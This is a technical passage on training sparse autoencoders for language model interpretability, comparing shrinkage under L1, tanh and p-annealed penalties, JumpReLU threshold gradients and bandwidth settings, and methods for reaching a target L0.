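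The best dictionary came from an autoencoder with an L0 of 99, even when the new codes used far fewer latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw the same pattern with L1 autoencoders. When they limited codes to 30 latents, the best L1 dictionary came from an autoencoder trained at an L0 of about 100. They caution that this may be partly an artefact, since L1 autoencoders have many very weak activations that inflate their L0. If the effect is real, it favours training with a smaller λ than the final code seems to require and making the code sparser afterwards. The smaller λ would also cause less shrinkage during training.

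The new codes differ from the old ones by more than a correction for shrinkage. For one interpretable latent that Google DeepMind examined, the activations from gradient pursuit and the encoder matched closely when strong and hardly at all when weak. The team looked at a few latents by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability. Bricken and colleagues worried that iterative solvers may find things the language model cannot use. That concern applies less here because an ordinary autoencoder learned the dictionary, but it still applies to the choice of latents on each input.

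A milder option, which follows from the overlap formula, is to keep the encoder's choice of active latents but replace their activations with f_LS, solved so that none is negative. This removes all the shrinkage without activating any new latents. With 64 active latents in the example run, computing the dot products between their columns takes about 9.4 million multiplications per token, a quarter of the number used by the encoder.

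### Penalties that level off

A different sparsity term can prevent much of the loss in the first place. For a penalty λp(f), the one-latent calculation gives

f = a − (λ/2) p′(f)

where p′(f) is the slope of p at f. Shrinkage is thus half of λ times the slope at the latent's own activation. A penalty that is steep near zero and flat further out removes weak activations and leaves strong ones almost alone. The table compares the slopes of several such penalties that researchers have tried, each for λ = 1 and unit columns:

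| Penalty | Slope at 0 | At 0.1 | At 1 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f (L1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh(4f) | 4 | 3.4 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| f/(f + 0.2) | 5 | 2.2 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| √f | unbounded | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| f^0.2 | unbounded | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

Anthropic's current sparsity term is the tanh one, weighted by decoder length:

λ [tanh(c f_1‖d_1‖) + … + tanh(c f_m‖d_m‖)], with c = 4

The penalty's slope is 4λ/cosh²(4u), where u = f_i‖d_i‖. At Anthropic's default of λ = 20, this is 80 at u = 0 and 0.11 at u = 1. A latent with a contribution of 1 therefore shrinks by about 0.05, and one with a contribution of 2 by about 0.00002.

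Because tanh levels off at one, each clearly active latent adds about 20 to the loss whatever its size, about the same as under an L0 penalty with λ₀ = 20. If the optimiser could find the lowest loss for each input, a lone latent would stay on only when its contribution exceeded √20 ≈ 4.5.

Gradient descent does not find that minimum, because a flat penalty has zero gradient. Suppose a latent is already on and its best contribution is 2. The loss is 20 at that contribution and would be only 4 with the latent off. But as the contribution falls from 2, the loss first rises, reaching 21.6 at a contribution of 0.59, and only then drops. Small downhill steps therefore leave the latent where it is. Under L1 with λ = 5, the same latent would shrink smoothly to zero.

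The steep part near zero has the opposite problem. At u = 0 the loss has a slope of 80 − 2a, so a latent that is off stays off unless its best contribution exceeds 40, on data whose mean norm is 48. Anthropic's practice of raising λ from zero over the whole run therefore looks necessary rather than just a refinement. For a feature of size 6.8, a latent can leave zero in this way only while λ is below 3.4, which covers the first 17% of the ramp, or about 20,000 steps in the example run. Anthropic does not give this reason for the ramp.

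Both calculations assume that the activation on each input can change independently, but a latent's encoder row and bias are the same for all inputs. If a latent responds weakly to many inputs and strongly to a few, it gets a strong push from the weak activations, and the resulting change to its bias also affects the strong ones. In Anthropic's recipe, the learned thresholds add another push.

The constant c depends on the scale of the data. On activations with a mean squared norm of 1, the equivalent settings are c = 4 × 48 = 192 and λ = 20/2,304 = 0.0087. Leaving c at 4 on such data makes the penalty close to L1, because a typical activation is 0.14, where the penalty's slope is still 74% of its value at zero.

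### Anthropic's change of mind about tanh

Anthropic first tried a tanh penalty in February 2024. At a given L0, replacing the language model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction damaged the model's predictions less than it did with an L1 autoencoder, often by a wide margin. But the latents were much harder to interpret, which the team traced to a larger number of very frequently active latents, some active on more than 10% of inputs. Neither varying both constants over a wide range nor making several small changes to the architecture fixed this. The team set the method aside and described Wright and Sharkey's refit as a promising alternative.

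The team was puzzled that even a large penalty did not eliminate the frequent latents, as it should if they survive because tanh puts too little total pressure on them. The flat part of the tanh curve may explain this. At a contribution of 2, raising λ tenfold from 20 raises the slope from 0.00004 to 0.0004, which is still negligible, so the increase puts almost no extra pressure on a latent that is strongly active on many inputs. This explanation would hold only if the frequent latents were mostly strong when active, and the update gives no figures on their strength.

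In June 2024, Anthropic compared ordinary L1 autoencoders with TopK and Gated ones, which also avoid most shrinkage. It counted how many latents were active on more than 1% and more than 0.1% of inputs:

| | L0 | Latents active on over 1% | On over 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |

Anthropic interprets this as showing that both newer types have more dense latents than the L1 autoencoder. For Gated autoencoders, this is true only at the lower cut-off; at 1%, they have fewer.

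Interpretability depended on how sparse the code was. With k = 100, dozens of latents were active on more than one token in ten, and the researchers could not interpret most of these. At lower L0, a blind rating of 100 latents found no discernible difference between the methods. The researchers concluded that reducing shrinkage commonly produces frequently active latents, that these are a concern only in dense codes, and that tanh "may not have been as pathological as previously thought".

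That is an argument by analogy. The comparison did not include a tanh autoencoder, and elsewhere in the same update the team still cites tanh as a method it abandoned because the latents were harder to interpret.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) takes the more favourable view in its title. It studies latents active on more than 10% of tokens in the Gemma Scope autoencoders. Gemma Scope uses an L0 penalty, so this evidence about the tanh penalty is also indirect.

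By January 2025, Anthropic had made tanh its standard sparsity term, combined with learned thresholds and a small penalty on inactive latents. Its update that month does not compare tanh with L1 or count frequent latents, and the team reports that it has not extensively ablated its choices. Anthropic's adoption shows that the complete recipe works well enough for its own research, but not what tanh contributes. Researchers outside Anthropic have also used the recipe. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), for example, follows it to train JumpReLU autoencoders.

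An independent test of a similar penalty gives a partly different picture. *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders* uses f/(f + 0.2) on the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and compares the results with a published L1 autoencoder:

| | L0 | Mean squared error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 reference | 14.6 | 0.00110 | 3,777 |
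| λ = 0.00003 | 19.3 | 0.00070 | 79 |
| λ = 0.00005 | 13.8 | 0.00078 | 94 |
| λ = 0.00009 | 9.3 | 0.00093 | 218 |

At λ = 0.00005, the new autoencoder has a lower L0 and about 30% less error than the reference. The change of penalty does not explain all of the improvement, because the new runs also had a loss term that revives rarely active latents, and the reference had lost thousands of latents that the new runs could use.

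One of these autoencoders, at λ = 0.00007, had seven latents that were active on more than 20% of tokens, while the L1 reference had none. On a quick inspection they looked reasonably interpretable. Several tracked the position in the text, one responded to short prepositions and another to tokens soon after a line break. The author also tried tanh, which gave a worse tradeoff between L0 and error but no very frequent latents, the reverse of what Anthropic had seen a little earlier. Whether such latents appear evidently depends on more than the penalty, probably including the layer, the constants and the rest of the training setup.

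### Lowering the power during training

Penalties of the form f^p with p below one also flatten out, though more slowly than tanh. As p approaches zero, f^p approaches one for every active latent, and the sum approaches L0. Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann tried the square root, p = 0.5, in 2024. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, go further and change p in the course of training, a method they call p-annealing. At step s the penalty is

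λ_s (f_1^p_s + f_2^p_s + … + f_m^p_s)

The power p_s stays at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then falls linearly to 0.2 by the end of training. The runs used 300 million tokens in batches of 8,192, or about 36,600 steps, so the plain L1 phase is 27% of training. The same share of the example run would be about 32,800 steps.

They start at p = 1 because the L1 penalty is convex, so for a fixed dictionary the search for the best code can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum. Penalties with powers below one are not convex, and the loss becomes harder to minimise as p falls. Their early experiments with low powers got stuck in local optima. At any power below one, the slope of f^p at zero is infinite, so an input does nothing to switch on a latent that is off for it. The L1 phase lets the dictionary form before this happens. Researchers in compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals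 from few measurements, had already used a similar technique.

Changing p changes the size of the penalty, so λ has to change with it. After each step the method keeps the activations of the last q batches and sets

λ_{s+1} = λ_s × (sum of f^p_s over those batches) / (sum of f^p_{s+1} over the same batches)

Readjusting λ keeps the penalty on recent data the same before and after the change in p. Without this adjustment, Karvonen and colleagues found that the penalty was far too weak in the early steps and that the outcome was worse than using one fixed power throughout. A weak early penalty is expected if most activations are below one, since lowering p makes such values larger. On data of mean norm 48, a constant λ would instead lose most of its effect late in training, because an activation of 6.8 becomes 1.5 at p = 0.2. The readjustment handles both cases, and only the starting λ needs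 converting between data scales, by the ordinary L1 rule.

With λ readjusted, we can estimate the effect on shrinkage from the slope of λf^p, which is p times the penalty divided by f. If all active latents have similar activations and the penalty stays constant, the slope at p = 0.2 is a fifth of the L1 slope, so a latent that lost 2.5 under L1 would lose about 0.5. Weak latents would lose more than this and strong ones less.

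Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on two small language models trained to predict moves in chess and Othello. Unlike with ordinary text, the true state of the board is known, so a researcher can check whether any latent matches a property such as a knight on f3. To compute their coverage score, they found the latent that best detected each property and averaged the detection scores. They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents.

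Annealed autoencoders consistently beat those with a constant L1 penalty, both on coverage and on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction. They had about the same coverage as Gated autoencoders, which need 50% more computation per training step. In some chess comparisons, though, the Gated ones preserved the model's predictions better. Both methods reduced the bias γ by similar amounts. γ was about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello, and the paper suggests that the models or the data may account for the difference.

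The paper's baseline loss uses the length of the error vector, not its square, so the λ/2 formula does not describe its shrinkage and its λ values cannot be carried over to the loss used here. The best coverage of any autoencoder was 0.48 in chess and 0.52 in Othello, far below the 0.98 and 0.99 scored by linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the known board states.

A test outside language models supports the idea that flatter penalties separate active from inactive units more cleanly. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) trained autoencoders on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with an L1 penalty and with a logarithmic one, whose slope also falls as the activation grows. L1 left no clear separation between small active values and negligible ones. The logarithmic penalty left a visible gap between them, which makes L0 much less sensitive to the threshold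 for counting a unit as active.

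## Training activation thresholds with an L0 penalty

Penalties that level off come close to counting active latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the count itself. The loss of their JumpReLU autoencoder on one input is

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ L0

where L0 is the number of pre-activations z_i above their thresholds θ_i. This penalty acts only on the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights train for reconstruction alone, as they do in a TopK autoencoder. But ordinary differentiation gives the thresholds no gradient.

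### Flat on each input, sloping on average

For one latent acting alone, with a decoder column of length one and a matching encoder row, the pre-activation z is the activation that reconstructs the input best. The loss is therefore λ with the latent on and z² with it off, as in the section on shrinkage. At λ = 6.25, an input with z = 3 has a loss of 6.25 when the threshold θ is below 3 and 9 when it is above 3. The loss is constant on each side of θ = 3, so its derivative with respect to θ is zero everywhere except at the jump.

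The average loss over all inputs does have a slope, because different inputs jump at different values of θ. Let p(θ) be the probability density of z at the threshold. Raising θ by a small amount δ switches the latent off on a share p(θ)δ of inputs. Each of these inputs loses an activation of about θ, which adds θ² to its error and saves λ. The slope is therefore

dE[L]/dθ = (θ² − λ) p(θ)

Gradient descent raises the threshold θ when it is below √λ, where the slope is negative, and lowers it when it is above √λ, where the slope is positive. The two terms balance at θ = √λ, the cut-off found earlier, which is 2.5 here.

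In a full dictionary, other latents explain part of the input. Let r_i be the residual when latent i is off and the others stay as they are. Switching latent i on with an activation of θ_i lowers the squared error by 2θ_i d_i · r_i − θ_i²‖d_i‖², which gives

dE[L]/dθ_i = ( E[ 2θ_i d_i · r_i − θ_i²‖d_i‖² | z_i = θ_i ] − λ ) p_i(θ_i)

The expectation covers only inputs whose pre-activation equals the threshold, since a small change in θ_i affects no others. The first term is the increase in error from turning the latent off for these inputs, and λ is the reduction in the penalty. The density p_i(θ_i) scales the slope but doesn't change the threshold at which the two terms are equal. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write the first term as 2θ_i d_i · (x − x̂), an equivalent form that counts the latent as half on at the threshold.

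Interference from other features can raise a threshold even when λ is zero. Suppose θ_i is 2.5, the decoder column d_i has length one, and other latents already account for whatever raised z_i to 2.5, so d_i · r_i = 0. Switching the latent on would then add 6.25 to the error. The reconstruction term lowers the threshold only if d_i · r_i averages more than 1.25 over inputs at the threshold.

### Estimating the slope from a batch

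A batch contains almost no inputs whose pre-activation exactly equals the threshold. Kernel density estimation, a standard way of estimating a density from samples, uses the inputs nearby. For a batch of N inputs, the estimate of the slope is

(1/(Nε)) Σ ( 2θ_i d_i · (x − x̂) − λ ) K( (z_i − θ_i)/ε )

The sum runs over the batch. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a rectangular K, which is 1 for pre-activations within ε/2 of the threshold and 0 elsewhere, so the bandwidth ε is the full width of the window.

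Training code does not have to compute this sum directly. It replaces two derivatives in the backward pass, where H is the step function that equals 1 when the latent is active:

- derivative of JumpReLU with respect to θ: −(θ/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)
- derivative of H with respect to θ: −(1/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)

With these straight-through estimators in place, automatic differentiation produces exactly the estimate above.

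For the lone latent at θ = 2 and λ = 6.25, an input just below the threshold has an unexplained component of about 2 along the column and contributes 2 × 2 × 2 − 6.25 = 1.75. An input just above it has no unexplained component and contributes −6.25. If the two halves of the window hold equally many inputs, the average is −2.25, which equals θ² − λ. At the balance point the contributions are +λ and −λ, so a single input doesn't show which way the threshold should move, and only an average over many inputs is useful. When θ is below about 0.71√λ, both halves push the threshold up, and the noise affects only how fast it rises.

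A narrow window gives a noisy estimate because it catches few inputs, while a wide one gives a biased estimate because it treats inputs some way from the threshold as if they were at it. The bias can make the threshold too high or too low. With λ = 6.25, the lone latent's correct threshold is 2.5. With ε = 2, it settles at 2.76 if pre-activations are evenly spread across the window, and at 2.22 if they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. With ε = 0.048, both values are within 2% of 2.5. An error of about 11% in the threshold is tolerable, since researchers tune λ by the L0 it produces.

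Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the rectangular window with triangular, Gaussian and Epanechnikov (parabolic) kernels on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, in runs of 2 billion tokens. The shape made little difference to the tradeoff between fidelity and sparsity.

### Two traps in the pseudo-code

The published pseudo-code departs from the text of Rajamanoharan and colleagues in two places. In one, the L0 term in the text compares pre-activations with the threshold, but the printed loss function uses the activations after thresholding, which are zero for every input just below θ. Unless θ is smaller than ε/2, only inputs in the upper half of the window then contribute to the L0 term's gradient on the threshold, which is half as large as a result. The lone latent's threshold balances at √(λ/2) instead of √λ, or 1.77 instead of 2.5 at λ = 6.25. The code therefore needs twice the λ to reach the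 same threshold as the equations.

A second problem is that negative pre-activations can push the threshold up. The code applies a ReLU before thresholding, which sets them to zero, and zero lies inside the window whenever θ is below ε/2. All the inputs with negative pre-activations, about half the batch at the start, would then raise the threshold until it reaches ε/2, even though the paper describes the ReLU as preventing negative values from affecting the gradient. This does not happen at the paper's starting values, where θ and ε are equal. It would happen with a bandwidth of 2 and a starting threshold of 0.1, so code for wide windows should exclude negative pre-activations explicitly.

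### How many inputs fall in the window

Rajamanoharan and colleagues set both the bandwidth ε and the starting threshold to 0.001. On their data scale, a random encoder row of length one would give pre-activations with a standard deviation of 1/48, or about 0.021, in the example run. The table is based on the assumption that these pre-activations are normally distributed. It shows how many inputs in a batch of 4,096 fall in one latent's window, both at this bandwidth and at Anthropic's ε = 2, which is about 42 times as wide after conversion. The last column gives the number of active latents per input in a random dictionary of 16,384 latents.

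| Threshold | Inputs in window, ε = 0.001 | Inputs in window, ε = 0.042 | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 78 | 2,794 | 7,878 |
| 0.03 | 28 | 1,321 | 1,228 |
| 0.06 | 1.2 | 123 | 33 |
| 0.09 | 0.007 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

As a threshold rises, fewer inputs contribute to its gradient. At the threshold where a random dictionary would reach a useful L0, the narrow window around it contains about one input per batch. Trained latents have more large pre-activations than the normal distribution predicts, because their features are sometimes present. But a good threshold lies in the gap between interference and real activations, where there are few inputs.

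In a reply to readers, Rajamanoharan acknowledged the concern but reported that the estimator works well in practice. He suggested that the penalty matters mainly for latents that are active fairly often, and that each step changes the threshold so little that the noise averages out. The arithmetic supports the second point. At 1.2 inputs per batch, 1,000 steps supply about 1,240 coin tosses, whose average has a standard error of 3%, while the threshold can move by about 7% at the paper's learning rate. His team also tried to reduce the noise with larger batches and momentum, keeping the number of training tokens fixed, but neither helped much.

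### A speed limit on thresholds

Besides the window count, Adam's limit on parameter changes might make thresholds slow to rise. Averaged over many steps, Adam moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train ln θ instead of θ to keep the threshold positive, so this limit applies to relative changes in θ. At their learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, θ can grow by about 0.007% per step. Going from 0.001 to 0.06 increases ln θ by ln 60 = 4.09, which takes at least about 58,500 steps. That is 3% of their own runs and almost half of the example run.

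Having fewer inputs in the window slows the threshold's movement less than proportionally, because Adam divides the gradient by its typical size. If a batch has μ inputs in the window on average, and all of them push the threshold the same way, its average speed is √(μ/(1 + μ)) of the maximum. This is 99% at μ = 78, 74% at μ = 1.2, and 8% at μ = 0.007.

The starting threshold and the learning rate therefore matter as much as the bandwidth. The next table gives the minimum number of steps for a threshold to reach 2.88 standard deviations of a random pre-activation, which is equivalent to the 0.06 above. The figures are for encoder rows of length one and a trainable ln θ. The SAELens rows use n = 2,304 and the learning rate from the library's sample L1 run.

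| Recipe | Starting threshold | Target | Learning rate | Minimum steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.06 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 58,500 |
| SAELens, before version 6 | 0.001 | 2.88 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 159,000 |
| SAELens, version 6 | 0.01 | 2.88 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 113,000 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 1.0 | 2.91 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,600 |
| Anthropic, if θ starts at 1.105 | 1.105 | 2.88 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,800 |
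| Anthropic, if θ starts at 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.88 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 16,800 |

With the older SAELens defaults, a threshold could not reach the required value within the 120,000 steps of the example run, even if every gradient moved it in the right direction. The initial threshold of 0.001 was copied from a paper that scales its data to norm 1, but the library scales to norm √n. This adds ln 48 = 3.9 log units to the distance the threshold must move, or 77,000 steps at this learning rate. A separate, higher learning rate for the thresholds would be a simple fix.

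### Published bandwidths on one scale

The raw values of ε differ by a factor of 2,000. Dividing by the typical norm of the inputs makes them comparable:

| Recipe | ε | Input norm | ε / norm | Starting θ / norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| SAELens, version 6 default | 0.05 | 48 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| SAELens, sample run with L0 penalty | 0.01 | 32 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
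| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 1.0 | 28 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 48 | 0.042 | 0.023 or 0.002 |

The recipes fall into two groups whose window widths differ by a factor of about 40. The sample run in the SAELens guide uses the narrowest window, one fifth of the library's default. The guide recommends widening the window if a run's L0 has not fallen.

A window width of 0.001 is also the default in the Kempner Institute's Overcomplete library, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for JumpReLU autoencoders on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. The window's effective width depends on the scale of the models' activations. The paper's batches of 20,480 tokens put five times as many inputs in the window as batches of 4,096 would, but they also mean a fifth as many threshold updates for the same number of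 tokens.

The share of the input norm is still an incomplete measure when encoder and decoder lengths are free, because the window's width in units of contribution is ε‖d_i‖, which depends on the length of the decoder column. In Anthropic's recipe, the columns start at a length of about 0.58, so ε = 2 covers a range of 1.15, or 0.024 of the input norm. Setting each latent's bandwidth to ε/‖d_i‖ would remove this dependence, as would applying the threshold to z_i‖d_i‖, with both θ and ε in units of contribution. OpenMOSS has an option similar to the second method, on by default, which multiplies pre-activations by the decoder length before the activation function and divides by it afterwards.

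Encoder length has an even larger effect at the start of Anthropic's runs. The example run initialises encoder rows with a length of about 0.08, so random pre-activations have a standard deviation of 0.08 on inputs of norm 48. The initial biases centre this distribution close to the threshold. A window of width 2 spans about 25 standard deviations, so every latent gets a threshold gradient from almost every input. If the rows later grow to length one, the same window spans two standard deviations, so a fixed ε behaves like a bandwidth that narrows during training.

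### Anthropic's changes to the method

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe uses the wider window, replaces the L0 penalty with the tanh penalty from the previous section, and changes the gradients in two ways.

JumpReLU jumps at z = θ, so lowering z past the threshold has the same effect as raising the threshold past z. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a substitute gradient for this jump to train only the threshold. Anthropic lets the gradient flow through the estimator to all parameters, which would let an input near the threshold change the encoder as well. However, Anthropic's printed formula omits the (θ/ε)K term that the jump would add to the derivative with respect to the pre-activation, so that derivative is 1 above the threshold and 0 below. An implementation that follows the formula still applies sparsity pressure to the encoder when a latent is weakly active, because tanh has a slope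 there, but not when the input is just below the threshold.

In replies under the forum post *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, Google DeepMind's researchers reported that they had tried extra substitute derivatives for the other parameters, but that this worked less well than training only the threshold. The two experiences need not conflict, because with a window 40 times narrower the encoder would get rare, large and noisy corrections. The researchers also reported that combining JumpReLU with an L1 penalty gave a worse tradeoff than the L0 penalty, so the gain does not come from the activation function alone.

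The second change is a loss on inactive latents, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss:

λ_P [ ReLU(θ_1 − f_1)‖d_1‖ + … + ReLU(θ_m − f_m)‖d_m‖ ], with λ_P = 3 × 10⁻⁶

As printed, the formula uses the activation f_i, which is zero whenever the latent is inactive, so the loss on an inactive latent is θ_i‖d_i‖. The gradient of this loss lowers the threshold but does not reach the encoder. Since θ_i stays positive, a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input would never switch on. The name suggests that Anthropic's code uses the pre-activation z_i instead. With z_i, the gradient also raises the encoder bias on every input where the latent is inactive, which can revive any latent. An implementation meant to revive latents should therefore use z_i.

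The coefficient is too small to matter for a live latent. If a latent is active on 0.4% of inputs, with a typical gradient of 1 on each, it gets a signal more than a thousand times stronger from the reconstruction error. The loss does matter for a dead latent, which gets no other gradient, because Adam rescales whatever gradient it gets. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the bias can rise by 1 in about 5,000 steps. Anthropic gives a related reason for the small value, that this loss acts on nearly every input while the others act only where the latent is active. Because the loss includes the factor ‖d_i‖, training can also lower it by shortening the dead latent's column, which is less useful. An implementation can prevent this by treating the length as a constant in this one term.

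The starting threshold is also ambiguous. Anthropic defines t as the logarithm of the threshold and initialises t to 0.1, which makes the threshold e^0.1 = 1.105. The matching example in the SAELens guide sets `jumprelu_init_threshold` to 0.1, and judging by its name, this option takes the threshold itself. The larger threshold fits the bandwidth better because its window runs from 0.105 to 2.105 and contains no negative pre-activations, whereas a threshold of 0.1 gives a window from −0.9 to 1.1. Printing the thresholds before the first step shows which value a library uses.

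### Why the newer recipe responds sooner

Practitioners report that Anthropic's newer tanh variant is easier to train than the original recipe. One user who had trained with both wrote in 2025 that with the original, L0 barely dropped until about a billion tokens into training, and raising λ seemed to have no effect before then. The same user never got the original to work on a toy model. With Anthropic's version, L0 responded to the coefficient as it does in an L1 run, and training needed far fewer tokens. In toy models with a known number of active features, L0 tended to settle near the true value over a range of coefficients, though less consistently than with an L1 penalty. The SAELens guide also describes the tanh variant as a bit easier to train, and advises at least 2 billion tokens for the original loss, about four times the length of the example run.

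The wider window is a plausible cause, since about a hundred times as many inputs fall within it at a threshold of 0.06, but no experiment described so far isolates its effect. The recipes also differ in their penalty, starting threshold, learning rate, initial biases and inactive-latent loss, and the speed limit on ln θ could account for much of the delay by itself. SAELens version 6 does not separate these explanations either, because it raised the starting threshold tenfold along with the bandwidth.

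Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide the strongest evidence that the original L0 loss does not need billions of tokens when its settings suit the data. In their runs without warmup, JumpReLU SAEs trained well on 200 million samples. They kept the original loss and its threshold-only gradients, but set both ε and the starting threshold to 1.0. The penalty λ also started at 1.0, so each threshold began at √λ, the balance point of a lone latent, and had little distance to cover. Their learning rate was four times that of Rajamanoharan and colleagues.

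The tendency to settle near the true L0 may instead come from how the estimator treats the tanh penalty. An L0 penalty enters the threshold's gradient as a jump of size λ, whereas the tanh penalty enters through its slope at the current activation. For a unit-norm column, that slope is 4λ at zero and almost zero once the latent is clearly active. For a lone latent, an input just below the threshold therefore pushes the threshold up whenever 4λ exceeds 2z, where z is the latent's contribution. At λ = 20, this includes every contribution below 40, on data of norm 48. An input above the threshold has almost no effect on it.

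By this calculation, the threshold keeps rising until the lower half of its window is empty. If a gap at least half a bandwidth wide separates interference from real activations, the threshold would stop there, and a moderate change in λ would not move it. Toy models with well-separated features have such gaps. In a language model, weak activations blend into interference, so there may be no such gap, and the threshold could rise into the real activations. This explanation is untested and depends on the formulas as printed. A histogram of pre-activations around the learned thresholds would test it directly.

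### Schedules for the bandwidth and the threshold

All the recipes above hold ε constant and let the optimiser adjust θ from its starting value. Schedules for either one remain largely untested, but the tradeoff between noise and bias suggests narrowing the window during training. A wide window early on would keep every threshold moving, and a narrow one near the end would remove the bias once thresholds are close to their final values.

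Silverman's rule of thumb, which chooses a bandwidth from the spread of the data and the sample size, gives some idea of the range. For 4,096 normally distributed pre-activations with standard deviation 1/48, it gives a rectangular window about 0.015 wide. Pooling 1,000 batches, which better approximates the effect of a slowly moving threshold, reduces the width to about 0.004. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use 0.001, which is narrower than both, and Anthropic uses 0.042, which is wider than both. However, the rule aims at accuracy over the whole distribution, and a threshold in the tail needs a wider window.

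Rajamanoharan suspects that a single bandwidth is too narrow for some latents and too wide for others, and that a separate bandwidth for each would improve training, but he notes that this requires a reliable way to adapt the bandwidths during training. One simple option is to set ε_i to a fixed fraction of the running standard deviation of z_i. The bandwidth then adapts to changes in encoder length, which removes the sensitivity to rescaling that a fixed ε has. A reader of the post proposed keeping the density estimate across several recent steps, which would reduce the noise without widening the window.

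Before testing schedules, four runs on the example data would help identify which setting causes the slow start. All four would use an L0 penalty and a mean norm of 48, and together they would cover every combination of bandwidth ε (0.05 or 2) and starting threshold (0.05 or 1.1). If the starting threshold is the main cause, both runs that start at 1.1 should respond early to λ. If the bandwidth is the main cause, both runs with ε = 2 should respond early. Each run should log the median threshold and the number of inputs per window along with L0, because a flat L0 curve looks the same whether the thresholds are moving slowly or getting no gradient.

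Until such results exist, the wide settings are the safer choice for a run of 490 million tokens. For data with a mean norm of 48, this means a bandwidth between 1 and 2 and a starting threshold near 1. The narrow settings have worked well in runs of 8 billion tokens, which are long enough for even slow-moving thresholds to converge.

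## Training to a chosen number of active latents

With the penalties described so far, a researcher chooses λ and finds out L0 when the run ends. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the relationship between the two as nonlinear and dependent on the model. The coefficients that Bussmann and colleagues used to bring JumpReLU autoencoders to three values of L0 show how much it varies:

| L0 wanted | λ on GPT-2 Small | λ on Gemma 2 2B |
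|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 32 | 0.0018 | 0.005 |
| 64 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |

Doubling L0 required dividing λ by about 2.2 on GPT-2 Small and by four to five on Gemma 2 2B. The relationship between λ and L0 is no more consistent with L1 penalties. In the Anthropic figures given earlier, doubling λ from 5 to 10 divided L0 by 1.9 at one site and by 3.8 at another.

The usual remedy is to sweep over λ. A few runs can be enough because the relationship between λ and L0 is close to a straight line on log-log axes. Interpolating between the first and last rows of the table predicts that an L0 of 32 needs a λ of 0.0018 on GPT-2 Small, which is correct, and 0.0045 on Gemma 2 2B, which would miss the L0 by about 5%. Two runs on either side of the target and a third at the interpolated λ are often enough. For the example run, this takes about 1.5 billion tokens instead of 490 million. Skipping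 the third run and using the nearest autoencoder from the sweep can miss the target L0. Bussmann and colleagues object that the original JumpReLU evaluation did this and so compared autoencoders with significantly different L0.

Three methods aim for a given L0 within a single run.

### Penalising the distance from a target

Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the L0 penalty with the squared relative distance from a target T:

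L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (L0/T − 1)²

The thresholds train with the same substitute gradients as before. Differentiating the new term with respect to L0 gives the ordinary L0 coefficient that would exert the same pressure:

λ_eff = (2λ/T)(L0/T − 1)

This is zero when L0 equals T. Reconstruction normally improves with more active latents, so training does not stop at the target. It settles slightly above, where λ_eff has grown to λ*, the ordinary coefficient that would produce the same L0:

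L0/T − 1 = λ*T/(2λ)

If the target T is 64 and λ* is 0.0027 (the earlier L0 coefficient of 6.25, converted to data with a mean squared norm of 1), then λ = 1 leaves L0 near 70, about 9% above the target, and λ = 10 leaves it less than 1% above. On data with a mean norm of 48, the penalty with λ = 1 would be 2,304 times weaker relative to the reconstruction error, and L0 would stay far above the target.

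Rajamanoharan and colleagues used λ = 1 on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They report final L0 values "close to their targets", which they plot without giving numbers. They also report a tradeoff between fidelity and sparsity similar to that of the ordinary loss.

In a much smaller experiment, Baker and Li (2025, *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*) trained JumpReLU autoencoders with 2,048 latents on a one-layer language model for 10,000 steps, with a target L0 of 256. L0 ended at 269.5, which is 5% too high, and the formula predicts an error in that direction. Lowering the target to about 243 in a second run should correct most of a gap like this.

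Their main experiments added noise. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent, and a random draw from that distribution takes the place of the pre-activation. The noise enters before the threshold, so it also affects which latents are active:

| Initial standard deviation of the noise | Final L0, target 256 |
|---|---|
| None | 269.5 |
| 0.08 | 269.0 |
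| 0.14 | 268.1 |
| 0.22 | 331.4 |
| 0.37 | 202.7 |
| 0.61 | 121.7 |

The standard deviation across random seeds was at most 5.9, so chance does not explain the large misses. Baker and Li attribute the two lowest values to noise pushing pre-activations below the thresholds faster than the sparsity loss could lower the thresholds. Fixing the number of active latents did not solve the underlying problem, since at the highest noise level a TopK autoencoder with exactly 256 active latents explained 25% of the variance in the data, while the JumpReLU one explained 34% with 122.

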